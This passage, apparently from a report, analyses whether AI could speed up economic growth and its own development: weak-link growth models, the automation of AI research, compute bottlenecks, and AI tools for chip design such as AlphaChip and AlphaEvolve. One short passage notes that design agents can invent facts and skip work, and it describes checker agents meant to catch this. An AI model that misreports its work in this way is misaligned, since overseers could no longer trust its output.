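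In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 per cent a year. In the slower version, this requirement makes no visible difference for the first 75 years.

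They also give a rough test for whether growth explodes:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is the yearly rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's initial growth rate. Growth keeps accelerating if Φ is above 1. With h = 0.5 per cent, x = 1.7 per cent, σ = 0.3 and g = 3 per cent, Φ is just under 1. With the computer industry's x of about 4 per cent, Φ is roughly 2.

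The slow version is therefore close to the threshold. Halving x reduces Φ to 0.57, while raising σ to 0.5 increases it to 1.3. Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 in their January draft and found growth beyond the threshold, with income 19 per cent higher by 2060. Even that acceleration was slow, so their forecast for the next few decades is more robust than their long-run forecast.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the dispute over AI and growth to economists taking weak links more seriously than AI researchers do. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that large gains will not come until machines take over the vast majority of these weak-link tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts that conclusion but allows that AI itself may advance rapidly. Bayesian Investor's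 *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

The weak-links arithmetic is compatible with Bayesian Investor's view. Jones and Tonetti base the speed of their fast case on an industry in which engineers automated one task at a time. If a single AI system learned to do many kinds of work at once, x could be far above 4 per cent, and historical data can't rule that out. The weak-links limit would disappear if machines could do every task, and Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages would eventually make such machines worth building even if they were expensive.

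### Whether AI can do the reorganising

General-purpose AI might also shorten the delay. A language model can write the software that connects two machines, draft new procedures, compare floor plans and answer a trainee's questions, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. AI could also help remove bottlenecks by finding redesigns that make a task unnecessary, even if it could not do the task itself. Unit drive, for example, eliminated most of the daily work of filling oil cups and tightening belts in the old factories.

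Reorganisation is itself a series of tasks, though. Suppose a factory needs two years to reorganise production, and planning, programming and writing instructions take 30 per cent of that time. If AI did all of this instantly, the project would still take almost 17 months, because people would still have to deliver and install machines and test the products. In the earlier growth example with *a* = 0.8, shortening the lag this much would reduce the doubling time from about 22 months to 19.

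Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that AI spreads quickly, but not yet the claim that it speeds up reorganisation. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Electric motors took nearly four decades from their first factory use to supply half of factory power, but that is a much stricter measure than whether a firm uses a technology at all.

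More than 80 per cent of the firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. This is consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but also with AI not being very useful to most firms. The survey covers many industries besides manufacturing, and executives may not notice small effects. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That is somewhat more than in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation and far less than in their fast one.

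## AI that does AI research, and how the gains reach hardware

AI companies report much larger effects of AI on their own work than the typical firm does. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude model "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Software research could therefore become the first part of any feedback loop to run mostly without people. The gains could then reach hardware because AI systems that do research could also work on chips, and because revenue from better AI could pay for more chips.

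### What the companies measure

Anthropic's figure uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

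IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A Claude model thus graded Claude's contribution, so any bias in its judgement affects the result. The index also measures who does the work, not how much that work speeds up progress. AI could take over many routine tasks while a few human decisions still limit how fast research moves.

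About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take this growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, but they have no data on how large the share is.

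The evidence on quality is more mixed. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. On problems where the goal is to optimise a number, such as a program's running time, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. But they often fail at complex debugging, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still can't solve some of OpenAI's research bugs that experienced staff can fix in hours or days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test on tasks from Epoch's own work in which none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee.

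### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, gave estimates between 1.4 and 2 times. Such estimates are hard to trust. An influential 2025 METR study measured the productivity of experienced software developers and found that AI had slowed them down.

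Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would not quadruple the pace of progress, because researchers also wait for experiments and training runs. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this would be a 40-fold gain, and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. If the pace rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a fourfold gain makes progress about 30 per cent faster on Anthropic's estimate and about 80 per cent faster on Redwood's.

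Public benchmarks can't show whether AI is speeding up its own development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes, because they measure what a model can do, not who or what improved it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. That was almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, and Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason at length before they answer.

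Mythos Preview brought another jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic tried to measure it by fitting one straight line to the index before a chosen model and another after it. Growth increases 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it comes at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview. A single strong model can produce that result, whatever made it strong. No independent series yet separates AI's own contribution from those of more compute, more staff and better ideas, and Chan and colleagues describe the companies' reporting as incomplete and uneven.

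### A network of research sectors

The model by Davidson and colleagues asks what would happen if AI did take over research. It extends the research equation from one technology to several that help one another, and has four parts:

1. Each sector, such as software or hardware, has its own research effort and its own diminishing returns.
2. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive. Faster chips, for example, let software researchers run more tests.
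3. AI does some share of the research in each sector. Better technology then increases the supply of researchers as well as helping the existing ones.
4. Better technology also raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more research.

The second and third parts form the "technological feedback loop", and the fourth forms the economic one. Automation strengthens both because money can buy chips to run more AI researchers, whereas the supply of human researchers is limited.

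To find out whether growth accelerates, one has to add up every route by which progress in one place speeds up progress in another. Cunningham and colleagues, who share an author with the earlier paper, write the condition with a table of numbers, the matrix M. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be the levels of the technologies and of the stocks of equipment. Each entry is

M_ij = percentage change in the speed at which X_i increases / percentage change in X_j

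with everything else held constant. Growth becomes explosive if

ρ(M) > 1

where ρ(M) is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, a single number for the strength of all its feedback together. With one technology, M has only one entry, φ + λ in the earlier notation, and the condition is the familiar one that this sum must exceed 1. With several, growth can explode even if no entry on its own would be enough.

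### Software and chips together

An example with two sectors shows how this can happen. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and H the computing power of a chip. The number of chips is fixed, so the number of AI researchers they can run is proportional to A · H. AI does all the software research but only 5 per cent of the chip research, and a fixed number of people do the rest. For diminishing returns, take the rough values from earlier: φ = −0.01 for software and 0.8 for chips, with λ = 1 in both. The two equations are

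dA/dt = c₁ · A^(−0.01) · (A · H)

dH/dt = c₂ · H^0.8 · (A · H)^0.05

Adding up the exponents gives the matrix:

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.99% | +1% |
| Speed of chip progress | +0.05% | +0.85% |

Neither sector would accelerate alone, since 0.99 and 0.85 are both below 1. In that case, growth explodes if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the amounts by which the sectors fall short of 1. The first product is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, and the second is 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015. The first is more than thirty times as large, and ρ(M) is about 1.15.

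In this example, software is so close to the threshold that a small contribution from better chips is enough to cross it. Better software adds AI researchers, a few of whom improve chips. The better chips run still more researchers, which more than makes up for software getting harder to improve.

Suppose software efficiency starts out tripling every year, a common estimate of its recent pace, and chips start out improving at the 35 per cent of Moore's law. Solving the equations numerically gives the following dates, counted from the moment AI takes over software research:

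| Effect of 1% better software on software progress | Share of chip research automated | Time until growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99% | 5% | Just under 8 years |
| 0.99% | 10% | About 5½ years |
| 0.80% | 5% | Just under 40 years |
| 0.80% | 3% | Never |

Small changes in the assumptions move the date by decades or remove it altogether. Published estimates of the returns to software research vary by much more than the difference between 0.80 and 0.99, so the evidence is not yet good enough to choose between the rows.

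### The singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues' simulation also includes the economic loop, and they calibrate it to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

"Singularity" here means a date at which quantities such as output and the amount of automated research become infinite. Growth would hit physical limits before then, as with the ever-shorter doublings described earlier. In the first row of the table above, software would be more than ten billion times as efficient by the end of the sixth year, while chips would be only about 14 times as good. Forethought guesses that software has room to improve about a trillion-fold. If so, it would reach that limit a few months after that, well over a year before the singularity.

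The six-year figure is also not a forecast from today, because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, and Anthropic found none of its own work at that level in August 2026. The simulation assumes only 5 per cent automation elsewhere, but for hardware even that would mean AI doing 5 per cent of the research at chipmakers and equipment suppliers, including laboratory work.

The abundance of AI researchers could also make human tasks the weak links of research. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. The earlier weak-links arithmetic gives an idea of how fast that is. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI that does 90 per cent of research with unlimited speed raises research effort at most tenfold. For effort to keep tripling every year after that, the human share would have to shrink from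 10 per cent to 3.3 per cent in the first year and 1.1 per cent in the second. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would have to shrink about 13-fold a year. The timing therefore depends more on when the last few tasks are automated than on when the first 90 per cent are. Freeing human researchers to concentrate on the remaining tasks would help, but only for a while.

### Whether the present loop is strong enough

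Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question: whether AI already improves itself strongly enough to keep accelerating without additional staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their calculation leaves out hardware and the economic loop and multiplies three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × research gain per point × points from better software

The product has to be greater than 1.

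Over a long period of steady progress, the **return to research** equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Estimates from around 2024 put efficiency growth at threefold a year, and both research staff and compute for experiments grew about as fast, so the ratio is about 1.

Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more points on the Epoch index. If more efficient software has the same effect as more compute, each additional point requires software that is roughly 15 per cent more efficient. In the paper's units, this is an elasticity of 6.5.

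The **research gain per point** is the least certain of the three values, because studies of AI's effect on productivity don't report it. Given the other two, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

To estimate how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. It assumes that AI gave researchers no net help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end. That is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a loop strength of 1. To reach that over the same period, AI would have had to make research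 almost 12 times as productive.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it came from staff who used Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also applies only to people's work, not to all of research. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, as one estimate of model development costs suggests, quadrupling its productivity might raise total research effort only 1.6-fold. That would mean 3 per cent per point and a loop strength of about 0.19.

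Other inputs could reverse or strengthen the conclusion. One estimate from February 2026 puts growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. With this value, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But the 100-fold growth in OpenAI's use of coding models suggests that research effort is growing much faster than before. If research effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency still only tripled, the threshold would rise to 23 per cent. The conclusion of "not yet" is therefore reasonable but very uncertain.

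Cunningham and colleagues expect the research gain per point to keep increasing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the loop strength averages 0.56 over about sixteen months, it could therefore be lower at the start of that period and higher by the end.

Davidson and colleagues work out what would follow if AI did all software research and some of everything else, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate what partial automation does now. One could accept both papers and conclude that the loop is too weak to be explosive today but would become so at full automation. The remaining disagreement is about the path from one to the other, especially whether the last tasks will be automated quickly or hold up the rest.

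Chan and colleagues also consider full automation, but with software alone. Using the average estimates given earlier, in which λ is suspiciously high, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They warn that the estimates come from years when compute grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from additional chips.

### Adding the money

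Economic feedback could make up for a software loop that is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for this but haven't yet estimated it. With their values, and if compute makes up two thirds of research spending, the total strength is

0.56 + 6.5 · b · (1 + 2/3)

where b is the proportional increase in a company's budget for each additional point on the index. The 1 stands for larger training runs, and the 2/3 for more experiments and more AI researchers. The total passes 1 if a point increases the budget by more than 4 per cent. With the lower loop strength of 0.19, the increase would have to be about 7.5 per cent.

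The revenue of AI companies has roughly tripled every year while the index rose by about 15 points a year, so each point corresponds to revenue growth of about 7 per cent. At face value, that suggests the economic loop may already be strong enough to matter, but the effect of capability itself must be smaller, because revenue would probably have grown even if models had stopped improving, as customers were still learning to use the ones they had. Most of the money the companies spend has come from investors, based on their expectations, rather than from current revenue, so spending could grow faster than revenue for a time and then drop suddenly.

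The formula also assumes that a company can buy any number of chips without changing their price. This is nearly true for one small buyer but false for the whole industry.

### Better at optimising, no better at making chips

Both routes to hardware depend on AI becoming good at many kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Tasks that can be tested quickly and cheaply favour narrow progress, but much hardware research relies on slow physical tests. The software loop could therefore accelerate while little changes for chip factories and most customers. In the two-sector example, the cross-effect from software to chips would then be well below 0.05.

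Narrow progress may also stall when the parts of model training that AI can't improve become bottlenecks. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast. The authors expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the easy gains, then slows until it learns to help with something else.

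Spillovers are possible too. An AI system working to improve a benchmark score might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with chip research and many other tasks.

### Experiments need chips

The most direct objection to a fast software loop is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI could increase the number of researchers much faster than anyone can increase the supply of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. An AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI reached expert level without needing more compute to run. But running those researchers would leave fewer chips for their experiments. In 2024 about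 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

How much this matters depends on how well additional thought can replace additional experiments. Suppose that the number of researchers increases 100-fold while compute for experiments stays the same, and that labour starts with a third of the weight and compute with two thirds:

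| How well researchers can replace compute | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| Not at all (fixed proportions) | None |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.5-fold |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 4.6-fold |
| Perfectly | 34-fold |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to work out which row is right from how AI companies' use of staff and compute changed with wages and compute prices. Their result was inconclusive because it depends on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can tell from a few small experiments whether an idea works, better software lets them run more experiments with the same compute. But if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the gain disappears, because software that makes each experiment more efficient also makes the largest models effectively larger, and the experiments must grow to match. According to Chan and colleagues,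 the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion in the second case.

There are reasons to expect something in between. Developers already use small models to predict how well large ones will perform, and a vast number of AI systems doing research could presumably improve those predictions or choose experiments more carefully. Yet some ideas help only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms raised training efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones.

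Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean. Let capability be

C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. Software research could then run far ahead of hardware without any visible effect, and a new data centre would release the stored-up gains all at once. The authors also offer a more optimistic explanation of the same data. Developers expected to have ever more compute, so they looked for algorithms that would work well at large scale. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for different ones and find them.

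Even if compute for experiments turns out to be the limit, AI progress could continue at its present pace. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, slightly faster than the threefold annual growth in research effort that Cunningham and colleagues assume. Even if researchers and compute had to be used in fixed proportions, research effort could keep growing at roughly its current rate as long as the chip supply kept growing at its current rate too. Automation would add little to that rate unless it also produced better chips or more of them.

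## AI tools that design AI chips

Google has used AI to lay out parts of its AI chips since about 2020. By 2026, AI agents could turn a short written description of a simple processor into a finished layout in half a day. But manufacturing a chip still takes months, which limits how much faster design can speed up this feedback loop.

### From an idea to a packaged chip

The stages overlap in practice, and engineers often go back to an earlier one when something doesn't fit.

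| Stage | What happens | What AI does in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers decide which processing units and how much memory the chip needs | Searches for better rules, such as which data to keep in fast memory |
| Logic | They describe the circuits in code, which software converts into logic gates | Writes and rewrites the code |
| Layout | Software and engineers place the components and connect them | Proposes positions |
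| Verification | They check that the circuits do what they should | Writes tests and traces failures |
| Masks | Computers correct the patterns for optical distortion, and machines write them onto plates | Speeds up the software for the optical calculations |
| Fabrication | A factory builds up the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer | Spots defects in images and suggests machine settings |
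| Packaging | Machines cut up the wafer, test the chips and connect them to memory | Helps inspect connections and predict heat |

AI has advanced most in the first four stages, where the product is a computer file that other software can test.

Verification affects the schedule more than its place in the middle of the table suggests, because a bug in silicon may require new masks and another run through the factory. Engineers simulate the circuit on many test cases and, where they can, prove mathematically that it behaves correctly for every input. Proof works especially well when AI rewrites an existing circuit, because software can prove that the old and new versions always give the same output. A new design has no old version to compare against, so an agent that misreads the specification may write a faulty circuit and a test based on the same misreading.

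### How AlphaChip places blocks

The best-known AI system for chip layout is Google's AlphaChip. A chip consists of dozens of blocks, each containing large components called macros, such as memory, and a huge number of small logic gates called standard cells. Long wires between components slow down signals and waste power, but placing components too close together can leave no room for the wires. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues calculate in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 cells have more than 10^2,500 possible arrangements, compared with 10^360 positions in the board game Go.

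AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many layouts and adjusts itself according to how well they score:

1. A neural network looks at the list of components and connections, and at the macros already on the grid. It gives every permitted grid cell a probability.
2. The system places the next macro accordingly and repeats this until it has placed them all.
3. A conventional program spreads groups of standard cells around the macros, treating the wires between them rather like springs.
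4. The system calculates a reward for the whole layout.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make choices that led to higher rewards more likely.

The reward is

R = −wirelength − 0.01 · congestion − 0.01 · density

so the best layouts have short wires and little crowding. It's only a stand-in for what engineers want to know, which is how fast the chip will run and how much power it will use. Finding that out takes conventional design software up to 72 hours per layout, far too long for a system that learns from thousands of attempts.

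The Google team first trained the network on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human engineers on all key measures.

The results for five blocks of a TPU, Google's own AI chip, are good but less uniform than the claim suggests. AlphaChip's worst timing violation, the amount by which the slowest signal misses its deadline, was smaller than the engineers' on all five blocks. The sum of its timing violations was smaller on two blocks and larger on three. AlphaChip's version of one block took up 16 per cent less area and used 12 per cent less power than the engineers' version, but on the other four neither figure differed by more than about 4 per cent.

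### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other researchers could not repeat the experiment because Google kept the TPU blocks confidential. The company released code seven months after the paper, but important pieces were missing. Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, wrote a favourable commentary for *Nature* when the paper appeared but later retracted it.

Kahng's group rebuilt the missing pieces of Google's method and tested it on public chip designs. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compares the method with human layouts, commercial software and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Annealing starts with a complete layout and repeatedly moves or swaps macros, accepting some changes that make the layout worse so that it doesn't get stuck. In the group's first tests, both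 annealing and commercial software did better than Google's method.

Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, adds several technical objections. The six-hour figure excludes 48 hours of earlier training. The reward includes no timing calculation, so the reported timing gains on five blocks could be noise. The system also places macros one at a time on a coarse grid and, unlike annealing, can't go back and improve an early choice.

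*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) replies that Kahng's group did not test AlphaChip's method at all. It says the group skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too soon and chose chips designed for older manufacturing technology. On one open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. The paper also describes a 2020 comparison at Google in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing where each came from. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with ties on the rest.

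Markov cites allegations of research misconduct from a lawsuit by a former Google employee. Goldie and her co-authors deny them, and say the employee told a Google investigator he had no evidence of fraud. They also point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023, investigated, and removed the warning a year later when it published an addendum by the Google team. At the same time, Google released a trained version of the method and named it AlphaChip (Google DeepMind, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*). According to Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, the release renewed the criticism.

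Cheng and colleagues have since repeated their tests to address most of Google's objections. They started from Google's trained network, added designs for a more modern manufacturing process, collected experience with about ten times as many computing processes as before, and trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest. Across nine test cases, annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, while AlphaChip had better total timing in six. Human experts mostly did better than AlphaChip on the larger designs. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases.

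The difference in computing time was even larger. For one processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, while annealing used about 900 and Cadence's program used fewer than three. AlphaChip's training was also unreliable, since one run could succeed and another fail with identical settings on the same machine.

These results are strong evidence that AlphaChip is no better than methods that use less compute on public designs. They don't rule out that it works better on TPUs after training on many similar blocks, and nobody outside Google can check. Goldie and colleagues report 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the Trillium generation. They argue, plausibly, that Google would not put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar product to defend a research paper. But the counts don't show how much worse the chips would have been with the best alternative,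 and only that difference contributes to a feedback loop.

Researchers are now pursuing the same goal with different methods. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for learning slowly, since it gets no reward until a layout is complete, and proposes learning the reward from human experts' layouts. Other groups use different kinds of neural network. Much of the recent work is on agents that choose and run the design steps themselves. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes these agents from networks that improve a single step.

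### AlphaEvolve and the gains inside Google

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for better programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it as an "evolutionary coding agent". A person supplies a starting program, some instructions and an automatic test that scores any program for the task. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out:

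1. It picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The system compiles the new programs and runs the test on them.
4. The best programs that also work correctly go back into the database.

AlphaEvolve keeps some programs that differ from the current best ones, because an unusual program may lead to a better one later. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Most mutations can be useless as long as the test reliably finds the good ones. The need for a quick, reliable test limits where AlphaEvolve can help. A computer can quickly count the gates in a circuit, but architects have no quick way to test a prediction of what AI models will need from a chip in three years.

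Google initially reported three gains from AlphaEvolve. The system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which frees an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources, according to Google DeepMind (2025). It also removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices, the main operation in AI models, and the new circuit had to pass verification. Google Cloud adds that AlphaEvolve made a heavily used piece of code in Gemini, Google's AI model, 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

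That last gain completes the feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, but it is small. It saves 1 per cent of training time, or about a day on a three-month run. Saving that much from a 23 per cent speed-up implies that the code took up about a twentieth of training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved only about 5 per cent.

The scheduling gain is worth more money because it applies to all of Google's data centres. Google had used the new rule for over a year when it published the figure, so the figure comes from real operation, although no outsider has checked it. But a gain of 0.7 per cent equals only about two days' growth in the world's stock of AI chips at its recent rate. It's also a one-time gain unless AlphaEvolve keeps finding more.

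A year later, Google reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a task that had taken people months. Google doesn't say how much faster or cheaper the new TPUs are as a result. How much the time saved on that task sped up the whole project depends on whether anyone was waiting for it.

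The same announcement includes an example from lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Substrate, a chip-manufacturing start-up, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its software for simulating how light forms the pattern. The software became several times faster, and Substrate used the time saved to run much larger simulations, much as earlier engineers used design software to attempt larger chips. Better simulations may reduce failed test prints, but they don't make the printing machine run faster.

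### Agents that design a whole processor

In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported a much broader result. According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the company's agent of the same name produced the complete layout of a small processor from a 219-word description in 12 hours, without human help. The agent wrote the logic and the tests, found errors, and revised the design until signals arrived on time at a clock speed of 1.48 gigahertz. A follow-up that *CHIA* (2026) cites took 80 hours to build an accelerator (a chip specialised for one kind of calculation) for running AI models.

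Verkor puts the processor's performance at about the level of an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011. That's impressive for half a day's work, but the processor is far simpler than an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors. Small processors of this kind are also among the best-documented designs in the field, so the underlying models were probably trained on many examples. The 12-hour process produces a layout file, and the chip would have to be manufactured to show whether the layout works.

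Engineers can test a new circuit more cheaply by loading it onto a programmable chip called an FPGA instead of manufacturing it, although it runs more slowly there than it would in custom silicon. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that used this method to improve a simple processor. They changed the logic, checked it, measured its speed on the FPGA and used the result to decide what to try next. A person still set the goals, suggested directions such as running several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop.

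Agents' mistakes matter more in hardware than in most software. *A3D* (2026) presents a set of agents that find the slowest parts of a program and turn them into circuits for an accelerator. To guard against invented facts and skipped work, it pairs each agent with a second one that checks the output and sends it back until it passes. This should catch many errors, but two agents based on similar models may miss the same ones.

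Investors are betting on much larger gains. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to have AI design the chips that will run future AI. Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced in January that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* notes that the company had no commercial chip, public benchmark or product at the time.

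Goldie aims to design a chip in a week instead of six months to two years, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares para que la IA* (2026). Goldie's company, Ricursive, optimises the whole chip at once, whereas conventional teams divide it into blocks. But etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* reports that Ricursive concentrates on the steps after the architecture and logic have been designed and the logic verified. If so, a customer would still need time for that earlier work before the week began.

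Ricursive has published one measured result since then, for an AI model called Ripple-65B. According to the company, as reported in DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi*, the model scored 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly ahead of much larger American open models. That benchmark tests general programming, so the score is weak evidence that the model can design a good chip.

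### What faster design can't shorten

Once a design is finished, manufacturing determines how soon the chip is ready. An advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of processing steps over roughly three to four months, and testing and packaging add some weeks. Most steps can't start until the previous one is finished, so more computing power does little to speed up a single wafer.

A new manufacturing process needs many such rounds. At first, a large share of the chips on each wafer don't work. Engineers change a step and check whether the yield, the share of working chips, goes up. If a full round takes three months, a team learns from only four generations of wafers a year. In practice it learns faster, because it runs several batches at once and can measure some defects early. AI could help choose which changes to try, and this may be more useful than faster layout.

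Adding manufacturing capacity takes even longer. The most advanced lithography machines typically take a year or more to build, deliver and install. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A new chip design usually doesn't need new lithography machines or a new factory. Forethought expects AI to speed up the quick steps first and then use the resulting progress to shorten the slow ones. That would require better machines and construction methods, which also take time to develop and install.

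An illustrative example shows how far design tools alone could go. Suppose that a chip needs 18 months of design, followed by 12 months of fabrication and ramp-up, the period in which a factory raises output to full volume:

| Design time | Fabrication and ramp-up | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 9 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| None | 12 months | 12 months |

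If a chip generation takes two and a half years, including 18 months of design, halving the design time makes the cycle about 1.4 times as fast, and eliminating it makes the cycle 2.5 times as fast. If every generation doubled performance, performance would grow by 32 per cent a year with the full design time, 49 per cent with half of it and 100 per cent with none. These figures are probably too optimistic, because much of the improvement between generations comes from better manufacturing processes, which don't arrive any sooner when chips are designed faster. Designers who release a new chip every year on the same process will find less to improve each time.

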